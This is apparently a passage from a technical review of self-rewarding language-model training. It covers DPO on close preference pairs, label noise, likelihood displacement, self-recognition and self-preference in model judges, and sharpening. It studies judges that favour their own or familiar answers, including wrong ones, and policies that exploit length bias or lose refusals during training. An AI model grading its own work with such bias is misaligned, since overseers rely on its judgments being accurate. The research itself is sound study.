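A narrower gap may matter less than expected because the chosen answers are improving at the same time. Pan and colleagues found that widening the gap added little when the chosen answers stayed the same, while improving the chosen answers at a roughly constant gap added 7.1 to 8.7 points on AlpacaEval. *AIR* (2025), a study of preference datasets, likewise found that pairs scoring 9 and 7 out of ten train a better model than pairs scoring 3 and 1. Neither study used pairs with almost no gap, where the cancellation should be worst.

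### A vanishing gradient cannot explain falling scores

If the gradient disappeared, the policy would stop changing and its scores would stay the same. Scores can fall only if training keeps changing the policy for the worse.

Training can still change the policy when the gradients are small. Most developers fine-tune with a version of Adam, an optimizer that divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's typical size. If all the gradients in a round are a ninth as large, Adam largely scales them back up. The effect on the policy then depends on whether the gradients from different pairs agree. If they point in unrelated directions, the policy changes without moving in any consistent direction.

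Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* by running DPO on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, in which both answers had the same score. Llama-3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 10.19% to 6.34% when both answers had high scores, and to 7.58% when both had low scores. Mistral-7B's rose slightly, from 1.24% to 2.42% and 1.93% respectively. Training on tied pairs therefore changed both models' behavior, even though the scores gave no basis for preferring either answer.

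However, two models can write very different answers that deserve the same score. Across UltraFeedback, Pang and colleagues found that pairs with a smaller gap in score tended to be further apart according to a separate model that represents texts as vectors, though they suspect a limitation of that model. In the Llama 3.1 8B run, the answers in a pair became more alike in text, which makes the gradient small, and at the same time in quality, which makes the label unreliable.

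### Close pairs are easy to mislabel

Suppose the policy's scoring errors on the two answers are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1 point. The error in the difference between the scores then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41. If the better answer is truly better by $g$ points, the probability of a correct label is $\Phi(g/\sqrt2)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The table also shows how much better the chosen answer is on average, counting mislabeled pairs as negative.

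| True gap in quality | Correct labels | Average advantage of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 0.52 |
| 0.32 | 59% | 0.057 |
| 1/9 | 53% | 0.007 |

When the true gap falls to a ninth, the labels become little better than chance, and the chosen answer's average advantage falls about 75-fold. The middle row suggests that the ninefold fall measured on Llama 3.1 8B could reflect only a threefold fall in the true gap, if errors were of this size. GPT-4o-mini's average included any pairs that the policy had labeled backwards, and those pairs would lower the measured gap.

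Scoring each answer several times helps less as the gap between the answers shrinks. Using three independent scores per answer instead of one, as in the 2024 procedure, raises accuracy from 76% to 89% at a gap of 1, but only from 53% to 55% at a gap of one ninth. Reaching 76% at the smaller gap would take 81 scores per answer.

A consistent bias does more damage than independent errors. Suppose the judge also gives longer answers a bonus of 0.2 points, and the worse answer is the longer one. The label is right 71% of the time when the true gap is 1, but only 47% of the time when it is one ninth, so training on pairs with the smaller gap favours the worse answer on average. As the true gap shrinks, a bias that was too small to matter can outweigh it. This could lower scores, and further rounds would not average the bias away. In the Llama 3.1 8B run, the policy's answers on AlpacaEval grew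 42% longer on average over the four rounds. That would fit a bias towards length, but better answers may also be longer, and the length-corrected score rose too.

*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) mathematically analyses random label errors in a simplified model that has to learn which of two replies suits which kind of prompt. It shows that error on new examples can stay near zero as long as the share of wrong labels is below one half by a margin proportional to $\sqrt{\log N/N}$, where $N$ is the number of pairs. The share of wrong labels is 26 percentage points below one half when 76% of labels are correct, but only about 3 points below when 53% are. Making up for that difference would take roughly 70 times as many pairs, ignoring the logarithm. The required margin also grows when the kinds of prompts are harder to tell apart. But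 the analysis assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong, so it doesn't apply to a judge that keeps making the same mistake.

Closer pairs also produced weaker results in an experiment on instructions with several constraints. In *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately on three sets of 5,000 pairs, which differed in how many more constraints the better answer met, as judged by GPT-4o-mini. The trained model met 83.2% of the constraints in one benchmark when the gap was at least three constraints, 82.9% when it was two, and 80.9% when it was one. The researchers attribute the drop to occasional judging errors, which can reverse the order of a close pair but rarely that of a distant one. Even the closest pairs improved the model, which met only 71.9% of the constraints before training.

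If mislabeling limits the loop, a better judge should help. Wang and colleagues reran the standard loop with scores from AutoJ, a separate 13-billion-parameter judge model, instead of the policy's own. After four rounds, the AlpacaEval win rate was 28.94%, compared with 19.69% for self-judging, and the Arena-Hard score was 13.8, compared with 8.8. But the length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate was 19.59%, no better than with self-judging, so much of the apparent gain on AlpacaEval may come from longer answers.

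### Likelihood displacement

Close pairs can also do harm even when every label is correct. The DPO loss can fall while both answers become less likely. Some other answer must then gain probability, and the loss doesn't determine which. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this *likelihood displacement* in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It is benign if the probability moves to an equally good answer, such as a paraphrase, and catastrophic if it moves to a much worse one.

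In their simplest experiment, they trained models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes".

A language model scores each possible next word by taking the dot product of the word's vector and a vector that represents the context. If "No" is preferred to "Never", the DPO update moves the context vector in the direction of "No" minus "Never". Suppose the word vectors have two coordinates, with "No" at (−1, 0.2), "Never" at (−1.2, −0.1) and "Yes" at (1, 0.2), and the first coordinate represents whether a word agrees or disagrees. "No" minus "Never" is then (0.2, 0.3), because most of the disagreement cancels, leaving a small shift towards agreement. Adding this difference to the context vector changes the score of "No" by −0.14,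 "Never" by −0.27 and "Yes" by +0.26. The update raises "No" relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but it also raises "Yes" relative to both.

The general condition follows from the gradient derived earlier. A small step on one pair changes the log-probability of the chosen answer by an amount proportional to

$$\lVert g_w\rVert^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle$$

*Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026) describes two opposing effects on the chosen answer's probability. Training on the chosen answer raises it, and training against the rejected answer lowers it to the extent that the two answers' gradients point the same way. If the gradients are equal in size, the second effect can't exceed the first, so the chosen answer can't lose probability in that step. A single pair can therefore cause displacement (a drop in the chosen answer's probability) only if the rejected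 answer's gradient is similar in direction but larger, which can happen when the rejected answer is longer or less likely.

Razin and colleagues derive a practical score, CHES, with the same form. It replaces $g_w$ and $g_l$ with the sums of the model's internal vectors over each answer, and reverses the sign so that a high score predicts displacement. They trained models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, each group with a different level of CHES score, and the chosen answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores. Two simpler measures of similarity did not predict this loss. One of them compares the final internal vectors of the two answers and resembles the measure Wang and colleagues used to track convergence, so a rise in Wang and colleagues' measure alone does not show that displacement is happening.

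In a setup close to a self-rewarding loop, Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two answers to each of a set of harmful requests. A separate judge preferred refusals, and a reward model broke ties. The model already refused most requests, so in over 70% of pairs both answers were refusals. DPO on these pairs lowered its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%, although the training was meant only to make it refuse. Gemma-2B-IT's rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Breaking the ties at random gave similar results, so poor tie-breaking was not the cause.

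Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length, prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but beyond that refusals fell again. Adding a term that directly raises the probability of the chosen answer also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less than filtering did. Displacement can therefore lower scores, especially for behaviour the policy has already mostly learned, though Razin and colleagues say it is often harmless in ordinary instruction training.

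### Using old answers as the rejected side

The remedy that Wang and colleagues propose keeps the two answers apart by taking them from different stages of training. Each round has five steps:

1. The current model and the initial model each write seven answers to every prompt, and the current model scores all fourteen.
2. The current model's best answer becomes the chosen one. The lowest-scoring of the fourteen becomes the rejected one, which in practice favours the initial model's answers as the current model improves.
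3. DPO on these pairs turns the current model into a temporary "future" model.
4. The future model writes seven more answers, and the current model scores them. If the best of these beats the chosen answer, it takes its place. The rejected answer stays the same.
5. DPO on the revised pairs, starting again from the current model, produces the model for the next round.

Since each round of this method trains two models, they compared two rounds of it with four of the standard loop. On Llama 3.1 8B, the method's AlpacaEval win rate was 29.44%, against 19.69% for the standard loop, or 27.94% against 19.92% after correction for length. Its Arena-Hard score was 14.6, against the standard loop's best of 9.4. Most of the improvement comes from the old answers. Using them without the future model gave an AlpacaEval win rate of 29.06% after four rounds, or 25.73% corrected for length.

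The method helps keep the two answers from becoming too alike, but they again come from different sources. If the initial model tends to write short answers and later models long ones, the policy can lower its loss by writing longer answers. Some results fit this pattern. With AutoJ as the judge, the second round raised the win rate from 31.30% to 35.40% but lowered the length-corrected rate from 26.61% to 19.87%. On Llama 3.2 3B, with the policy judging itself, the two rates also moved in opposite directions. Length cannot explain all the results, since the 8B model's accuracy on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, rose from 53.0% to 56.3%, compared with 55.0% for the standard loop. The sources are also versions of one model, so they probably differ less in style than GPT-4o and a small policy do.

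### Close pairs may need a different loss

Another option is to keep the close pairs and change how the policy learns from them. Pang and colleagues confirmed that DPO on UltraFeedback works worse on pairs with small score gaps than on pairs with large ones. Their method, MixDPO, applies DPO to the clear pairs, starting with the clearest, and then uses supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers from pairs whose scores differ by less than 0.5. The policy never trains against the rejected answer in a close pair, so the training signals from two similar answers cannot cancel, and those pairs cannot cause the displacement described above.

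On Llama-3-8B, MixDPO reached a length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate of 14.42%, compared with 9.37% for plain DPO and 8.85% for a method that discards difficult pairs. On Arena-Hard, it scored 16.6, below plain DPO's 20.4. Methods designed to prevent displacement, including filtering by CHES score, all scored below plain DPO on AlpacaEval, which fits the view that displacement is often harmless in general training.

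The gain is fragile. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1 cut the length-corrected win rate to 6.48%, and raising it to 1.5 cut it to 3.80%, almost the same as before training. When Pang and colleagues swapped the most difficult tenth of the pairs with the next tenth to imitate scoring errors, the win rate fell to 8.72%. Fine-tuning on all the chosen answers without DPO gave just 0.27%. Pang and colleagues note that the final stage also counteracts DPO's tendency to produce overlong answers, so part of the benefit may come from shorter answers.

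MixDPO is also hard to carry over to a self-rewarding loop. UltraFeedback's answers come from many models, so a policy can learn from a good one even if the label is a weak guide to which answer is better. In a loop, the chosen answers would be the policy's own. Wang and colleagues tested a version of this on Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuning the policy in each round on the answers it had rated highest. The AlpacaEval win rate rose from 5.96% to 7.33% in two rounds but fell to 5.59% by the fourth.

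## Do models recognise their own writing, and do they favour it?

When a policy labels its own training data, any bias in its judging can determine which answers it learns from. Researchers have studied self-preference more than any other such bias. Judges may favour their own text because they recognise it. Panickssery and colleagues tested this in 2024 with two measurements that most later studies have copied or adapted.

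### How the measurements work

They took 1,000 news articles from each of two datasets, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, which come with human-written summaries. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model summarised the same articles.

In the pairwise measurement, researchers gave a model two unlabeled summaries of one article, its own and one by a person or another model. One prompt asked which summary the model wrote, to measure self-recognition, and a separate prompt asked which was better, to measure self-preference. The score was the probability that the model assigned to its own summary as the answer. The researchers ran every pair in both orders and averaged the scores, because swapping the summaries reversed GPT-4's preference in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5's in 58% and Llama 2's in 89%.

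In the individual measurement, the model receives a single summary and outputs either a yes-or-no answer to whether it wrote the summary or a quality rating from 1 to 5.

When shown pairs of summaries, GPT-4 picked out its own with 73.5% accuracy without any fine-tuning. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were all most accurate when the other summary was written by a human, and Llama 2 could not tell its own summaries from those of the two GPT models. Accuracy fell when the models saw one summary at a time, and GPT-4 then answered that it had not written almost all of them, including its own. After fine-tuning on summaries of 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both exceeded 90% accuracy on pairs. The better a model recognised its own summaries, the more it favoured them, and the relationship was roughly linear.

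This suggests that recognition causes preference, though Panickssery and colleagues say that the correlation does not prove it. As a check, they fine-tuned models on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the summaries' length or number of vowels, and these models showed the same linear relationship between recognition and preference. They take this as evidence that fine-tuning did not distort the result. But it would also fit a simpler explanation, that a model uses the same underlying judgment to answer both the recognition and preference prompts, so anything that shifts one answer shifts the other.

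### Later tests of recognition

In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) tested up to 21 models on summaries, conversations, safety questions and code. They found much support for the simpler account, that models pick the text they prefer. Models tended to say they had written whichever text they rated higher. In paired comparisons, differences in preference accounted for 61% to 89% of the variation in recognition, depending on the type of text. Models were also good at picking out their own text when the other came from a weaker model, but did worse than chance when it came from a stronger one, as they would if they always picked the better answer. Some recognition probably remains, because the fitted accuracy against an equally strong model was still above 50% for 21 of 23 model configurations.

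Length can also make a model appear to recognise its own writing. Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, asked commercial models to pick out their own Python programs. Claude Haiku 4.5 was 84% accurate against DeepSeek-V3 but only 32% accurate against GPT-5. Its program was longer than DeepSeek-V3's in 89% of pairs and longer than GPT-5's in 33%. Across 14 such model pairings, accuracy correlated at 0.93 with how often the model's own program was longer.

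They also showed models one program at a time and measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of a model's own programs that it accepts and the share of other programs that it rejects. A model that always answers "no" scores 50%. The five models scored between 49% and 58% on every benchmark.

Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, had reported similar failures with prose. Ten models each wrote 100 short texts and 100 longer ones, and every model then judged all of them. Asked whether they had written a given text, the models averaged 82% accuracy on the short texts and 72% on the long ones. Always answering "no" would have scored 90%, though that is a harsh baseline because a model can reach it by denying everything. A second test gave clearer evidence. When the models had to choose the writer from a list of all ten, they were right 10% to 11% of the time, which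 is about chance. On the longer texts, 97.7% of their choices were GPT or Claude models, which had written 40% of those texts.

At least one model is much better at recognising its own writing in some texts. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct whether it had written various one-sentence news summaries, about 30 of each kind. It gave a probability of 0.85 to 0.88 for its own summaries and close to zero for human ones. But it was about as confident that it had written summaries by its base model, the version before post-training. For summaries it had written while playing a pirate, the probability was only 0.05. It apparently recognised the style of its default assistant persona rather than its own authorship.

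### Reacting to a text without being able to say who wrote it

A model's output can depend on whether it is reading its own text even when it cannot answer questions about authorship. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured this through entropy, which describes how uncertain a model is about the next token:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

Here $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$. A model that spreads its probability evenly over ten tokens has an entropy of 2.3, while one that gives 99% to one token and 1% to another has an entropy of 0.06.

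Five large models each read their own and the other four models' answers to the same 20 prompts. Every model had its lowest average entropy on its own answers. The difference was between 0.1 and 0.4 for models with around 70 billion parameters and close to zero for models with around 2 billion. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B did not show this difference.

G. and Lindsey trace part of the effect to surprise. A model internally represents how unlikely the latest token was under its own predictions. When they artificially increased that signal, the model became less certain about the next token, and when they reduced it, the model became more certain. A model's own text contains few tokens it finds unlikely, so the entropy of its predictions stays low even without an internal record of who wrote the text.

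Models seem to use a different mechanism to answer questions about authorship. Developers can "prefill" a reply by writing its opening words for the model. When Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, prefilled an out-of-place word, "bread", Claude Opus 4.1 described it as an accident. When Lindsey inserted the model's internal representation of "bread" into its activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as intended. So the model was checking the word against its earlier internal state, though Lindsey stresses that such abilities are unreliable.

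G. and Lindsey found a similar check in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They asked the model to think of a food and describe it, then to report whether someone had prefilled its answer. Before it reported, they replaced its stored representation of the question with that of a request to describe haggis. The model then reported a prefill, although it had chosen its topic freely. The swap produced such false reports in all eight subjects they tried. Its effect did not pass through the representations of surprise and entropy, so the two kinds of recognition appear to be separate.

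In a self-rewarding loop, the judge reads each answer as text in a new prompt, so it has no earlier plan to check the answer against. It could still react to text it finds unsurprising. G. and Lindsey followed one model, OLMo-3 32B, through its training. After supervised fine-tuning, the model's own text lowered its entropy only when the text appeared as the assistant's reply. After DPO, this also happened when the text appeared in the user's message, where a judging prompt would normally put it.

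A model can also hold information about authorship that its answers don't reflect. In *Cognitive Surgery*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen3-8B whether it had written individual texts, and it was right only 39% of the time on average. Accuracy rose to 83% with a method that identified the writer from the model's final internal representations, then edited those representations to bring out the right answer. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) likewise finds that such signals are spread across most of a network's layers. But the method in *Cognitive Surgery* learned from labeled examples from each source, so its success shows only that the model represents differences between the texts, which could simply be differences in style.

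### Recognition, familiarity or better answers?

Suppose a judge model rates its own answer about nosebleeds above another model's. The judge may have recognised the answer as its own. It may favour phrasing it can easily predict, whoever wrote it. Or its answer may be better.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, argue that predictability explains self-preference. They first compared models' judgments with human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. When people preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 agreed with them 94.5% of the time. When people preferred the other model's answer, it agreed only 42.5% of the time. This gap of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight models they tested.

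They then turned to perplexity, a standard measure of how unfamiliar a text is to a model:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y) = \exp\Big(-\tfrac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})\Big)$$

The sum runs over the $T$ tokens of the answer $y$, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. A perplexity of 2 means that the model gave the tokens a typical probability of one half. Four of six open models favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. For those four, the preference changed little when the pair included the judge's own answer. A model's own answers usually have low perplexity under that model, so this preference alone would lead it to favour them. However, Wataoka and colleagues could not obtain perplexities for GPT-4, the judge with the strongest self-preference.

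A model's claims of authorship must depend on more than how familiar a text is. In G.'s experiment, the Llama model almost always predicted the next word of famous texts such as the Declaration of Independence with high confidence, yet it correctly answered that it had not written them. A model asked to judge quality could still favour familiar text.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style from the comparison in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. Ten models each chose sets of 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 prewritten sentences, and then all ten judged the sets on a seven-point scale without knowing which model had chosen them. A simple classifier could still identify the model from its choices 51% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. After adjusting for the quality of each model's choices and the harshness of each judge, the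 researchers found an average advantage of 0.18 points for a judge's own choices. This fell to 0.003 points when they left out two judges whose scores barely varied.

Telling the judges who had made a choice did change their scores. Sets labeled "your own selection" averaged about 4.9, and sets labeled as another language model's averaged about 4.5, whether or not the label was true. All ten judges scored sets higher when the sets were labeled as their own. Panickssery and colleagues found a similar effect on one of their two datasets, where GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference when the names on the summaries were swapped. A training loop can avoid this effect by leaving authorship out of the judging prompt.

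Style also mattered for code. Barkhordar and Thapa found one clear case of self-preference, in Claude Haiku. It disappeared when they removed comments, documentation and type annotations from the programs and gave the variables neutral names. These edits did not change how many programs passed their tests. The result fits either recognition or familiarity, because both could depend on the features they changed.

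After St. Amand and colleagues trained three models to recognise their own text, the models typically chose it 25 percentage points more often in pairwise comparisons. This is the best evidence that recognition can cause preference, but it is much less clear that ordinary models favour their own writing for this reason.

### How much of the preference is justified?

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used questions whose answers a program can check. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven other models in mathematics, factual knowledge and coding. The researchers looked at pairs in which only one answer was correct. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer in mathematics, that answer was correct 97% of the time. For the strongest models, the figure was between 81% and 89% in factual knowledge and coding.

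These figures can hide a model's bias towards its own answers. A model that is correct in 90 out of 100 such cases can choose its own answer every time and still be right in 90% of its choices. Cases where the model's own answer is wrong are a better test. In those cases, Qwen2.5-72B still preferred its own answer 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on factual questions. Stronger models made fewer mistakes but were more likely to prefer their own answer when it was wrong.

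Even this need not be favouritism, because a model that cannot solve a problem may also be unable to judge other answers to it. A judge that guessed would choose its own wrong answer half the time. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this. For each question the judge got wrong, they replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer and kept the same competing answer. A judge that favours its own work should be more likely to vote for its own mistake than for another model's. Where a task had no checkable answer, other language models decided which answer was worse. The table shows the judge's average probability of voting for the worse answer in a selection of their results.

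| Judge | Task | When it was the judge's own | When it was another model's | Difference (points) | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Mathematics | 54% | 34% | +20 | 20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Factual questions | 65% | 42% | +23 | 58 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | General instructions | 39% | 32% | +7 | 2,038 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics | 33% | 38% | −5 | 129 |
| GPT-4 | XSUM summaries | 47% | 70% | −23 | 104 |

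Across all their experiments, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. On the summaries from the work that started this line of research, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were more likely to vote for another model's worse summary than for their own. This removes much of the original evidence for favouritism, although GPT-5, also a language model, judged which summaries were worse.

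The figure of 10.4% is low partly because the original measure overstated bias. A judge that chose at random would have scored 50% on it. Some of the larger models, including Qwen2.5-72B, still show a substantial preference after the control, although the number of cases is small.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) found larger biases with a different method in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. They gave judges one narrow question at a time, such as whether a program would pass a particular test. For tests that the programs failed, they compared how often a judge wrongly passed its own programs with how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 1.8 times as likely to wrongly pass its own, and GPT-5 was 20 times as likely. GPT-5's verdicts were 97% accurate overall, so its ratio compares two small error rates. When judges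 checked whether responses followed simple instructions, such as avoiding commas, the ratios were between 0.98 and 1.47, and most were not clearly different from 1.

Pombal and colleagues report that the bias persists after they control for task difficulty and judge quality. Neither control would remove the effect of a misunderstanding that the judge shares with the writer. If GPT-5 misreads a problem, it may write a program that fails a test and then, because of the same misreading, conclude that the program passes. This repeated mistake would look like favouritism in the results.

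### When every candidate is the model's own

A uniform bonus for the policy's own writing cancels out when the policy wrote every candidate, but a liking for familiar text does not. Suppose the judge's score has two parts:

$$s(y) = q(y) - c\,\log \mathrm{PPL}(y)$$

Here $q(y)$ is the judge's estimate of quality, and $c$ is the strength of its liking for familiar text.

Suppose the judge's estimate of quality is 3.8 for an answer that recommends leaning forward during a nosebleed and 3.5 for one that recommends tilting the head back. The policy has often produced the second answer, which has a perplexity of 2, compared with 3 for the first. With $c = 1$, the lower perplexity gives the second answer an advantage of $\log 3 - \log 2$, or about 0.4 points, which exceeds the 0.3-point difference in quality. The judge therefore prefers the bad advice, and the loop trains the policy towards the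 answer it was already more likely to write.

It is uncertain how strong this effect is in practice. Wataoka and colleagues compared answers from different models, and the perplexities of those answers probably varied more than they would among several answers from one policy. Their main comparison also used early open models as judges, though the researchers saw the same pattern in Llama 3.1.

In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, models answered by choosing the most probable token at each step, so each judge's own answer was close to its most likely one. Qwen2.5-72B's 86% therefore suggests that a judge may have trouble preferring a correct but less typical answer to its usual mistake. In a self-rewarding loop, the correct answer would come from the same policy as the mistake and might look more familiar, which could make it easier to accept.

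Roytburg and colleagues' control is also less reassuring for training than for evaluation. It subtracts the judge's tendency to vote for other models' wrong answers, because that tendency is not self-preference. But a wrong label trains the policy in the wrong direction whatever caused it. In the table, Qwen2.5-72B had a 34% probability of voting for another model's wrong answer in mathematics, and a self-rewarding loop would turn such votes into training data.

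Having the judge reason before it gives a verdict may reduce self-preference. Chen and colleagues found that reasoning made models less likely to favour their own wrong answers, and that long reasoning helped most. But Roytburg and colleagues, with their control in place, found no consistent benefit, and Qwen models sometimes showed more self-preference after reasoning. In the 2024 self-rewarding procedure, the judge wrote only a short justification before its score.

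Self-preference in the strict sense could matter again in the method from *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, where the current policy scores both its own answers and those of its initial version. If it favoured its own style, its answers would be chosen more often and the initial version's would be rejected more often. This bias would be hard to notice because the method is designed to produce that outcome anyway. It would do harm on prompts where training had made the policy worse, because the policy would be less likely to prefer the initial version's better answer.

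## Does a model's own label add anything to what it already believes?

If a judge went only by how familiar an answer looked, its labels would repeat information already in the policy's probabilities. In the simplest case, there is no judging prompt, and the reward for an answer is the logarithm of its probability under the policy. This case shows what training does when the label adds nothing, and therefore what a prompted judge would have to contribute.

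### Rewarding an answer for being likely

Training on a reward usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting policy $\pi$. For a new policy $q$, the quantity to maximise on one prompt is

$$\sum_y q(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when $q$ equals $\pi$ and positive otherwise. Collecting the terms gives

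$$-\beta\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{\pi^*(y)} + \beta\log Z, \qquad \pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities in $\pi^*$ sum to 1. Since $Z$ does not depend on $q$, and the first term is another KL divergence with a minus sign, the maximum is at $q=\pi^*$. The best new policy therefore multiplies each old probability by the exponential of the reward over $\beta$ and rescales.

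With $r(y)=\log\pi(y)$, the exponential becomes $\pi(y)^{1/\beta}$, so

$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi(y)^{1+1/\beta}$$

Huang and colleagues derive this update in their work on sharpening. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, point out that the same update is also the target of power sampling, a way of drawing better answers from a model without training it. Raising probabilities to a power above 1 widens the gaps between them without changing their order.

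Suppose a prompt has three possible answers with probabilities 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. With $\beta=1$, a round squares the probabilities and rescales them, giving about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. A second round gives 0.87, 0.11 and 0.02. If the second answer is correct, two rounds have cut its probability from 30% to 11%, and a third would leave less than 2%. Probability concentrates on the first answer faster when $\beta$ is smaller. At $\beta=0.1$, the exponent is 11, and a single complete round would give the first answer more than 99%.

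### Why sharpening can still help

Huang and colleagues argue that sharpening can make a model's knowledge easier to use, even though the policy in this example learns nothing it did not already express. A model can easily compute the probability of an answer it is given. Finding its most likely answer among all possible ones can be extremely hard, and ordinary sampling may rarely produce it, but training can do that search in advance.

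*Sharpen Without Search* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) describes the favourable case, in which the correct answer is more likely than any single wrong answer but less likely than all the wrong answers combined, so the model usually gets the question wrong. The table compares three invented prompts. The correct answer starts at 30% in each, and every round squares the probabilities.

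| Wrong answers at the start | Correct at start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at 50%, one at 20% | 30% | 24% | 11% | 2% |
| Seven at 10% each | 30% | 56% | 92% | 99.9% |
| One at 35%, seven at 5% each | 30% | 39% | 35% | 23% |

Starting accuracy is the same in all three cases, so it does not predict whether sharpening will help. That depends on whether the errors are scattered or concentrated on one wrong answer. In the last row, the first round helps because it mostly removes scattered errors. After that, the main alternative to the right answer is a wrong answer that is slightly more likely, and further rounds make it more likely still. An early improvement is therefore no evidence that more rounds will be safe.

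Tomihari and Sato express the condition as a covariance between the true reward and the self-reward. For answers that are simply right or wrong, it takes an easily readable form. If $\alpha$ is the exponent and $P$ the probability of a correct answer, then

$$\frac{dP}{d\alpha}=P(1-P)\big(\bar\ell_{\text{right}}-\bar\ell_{\text{wrong}}\big)$$

where each $\bar\ell$ is the average of $\log\pi(y)$ over right or wrong answers, weighted by their current sharpened probabilities. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the difference in brackets the self-reward gap. More sharpening helps while it is positive and hurts once it is negative. In the last row of the table, it changes sign shortly after the first round.

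Huang and colleagues looked for this relationship in real models. They sampled 50 answers per prompt, kept the one with the highest probability, and tested up to seven models on mathematics, logic and science questions. For every combination of model and task, this method was more accurate than drawing a single random answer, but it did not always beat greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at each step. Accuracy sometimes fell as the number of samples grew. One cause was that a model could be too weak for its probabilities to be a useful guide. Another was that short answers tend to have higher total probability, because every extra token lowers it, so the method chose answers that skipped the reasoning.

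They then fine-tuned two models on their own most likely answers. Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, improved on its original greedy accuracy by about 19% on MATH, a set of competition problems, but by only 2% on the easier GSM8K. These figures are somewhat favourable because the researchers chose combinations that had looked promising and reported the best checkpoint from each run. More recently, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues trained a model towards its own sharpened distribution and reported gains of up to 23.0 points on a MATH subset and 27.3 points on GSM8K over sampling from the untrained model at the same temperature. So a label that adds no information can still improve accuracy a lot when a model's errors are scattered.

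*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) analyses rewards based on a model's confidence or on agreement among its samples, including majority rewards, and finds that all of them sharpen the model's initial distribution. In the paper's experiments, performance rose and then fell with every such method, and the timing depended mainly on the starting model. The analysis excludes general self-rewarding with a prompted judge.

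### What the convergence theorems guarantee

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* proves that repeated training of this kind converges. In each round, the policy writes two answers to each of $n$ prompts, and each answer's reward is its log-probability. Training then uses a variant of DPO that fits the size of the difference between the two rewards, not just which is larger.

The proof makes several assumptions. The class of models under consideration, $\Pi$, must contain the ideal updated policy. The policy's top answer must always have probability of at least $c$, for every prompt and in every round. It must also beat the runner-up by a margin of at least $\gamma$ in log-probability. Finally, $\beta$ must be no larger than roughly $1/\sqrt n$. After $T$ rounds, the share of prompts on which the policy gives its own top answer a probability of $1-\delta$ or less is then at most about

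$$\frac{S+F_T}{\gamma\,\delta\sqrt n}$$

with high probability, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Here $S=1/\sqrt c$ and $F_T=\sqrt{\kappa_0/(1+\sqrt{nc})^{T-1}}$, where $\kappa_0$ is the average, over prompts, of one divided by the starting policy's probability for its top answer. A policy that always gives its top answer 50% has a $\kappa_0$ of 2, and one that gives it 1% has a $\kappa_0$ of 100.

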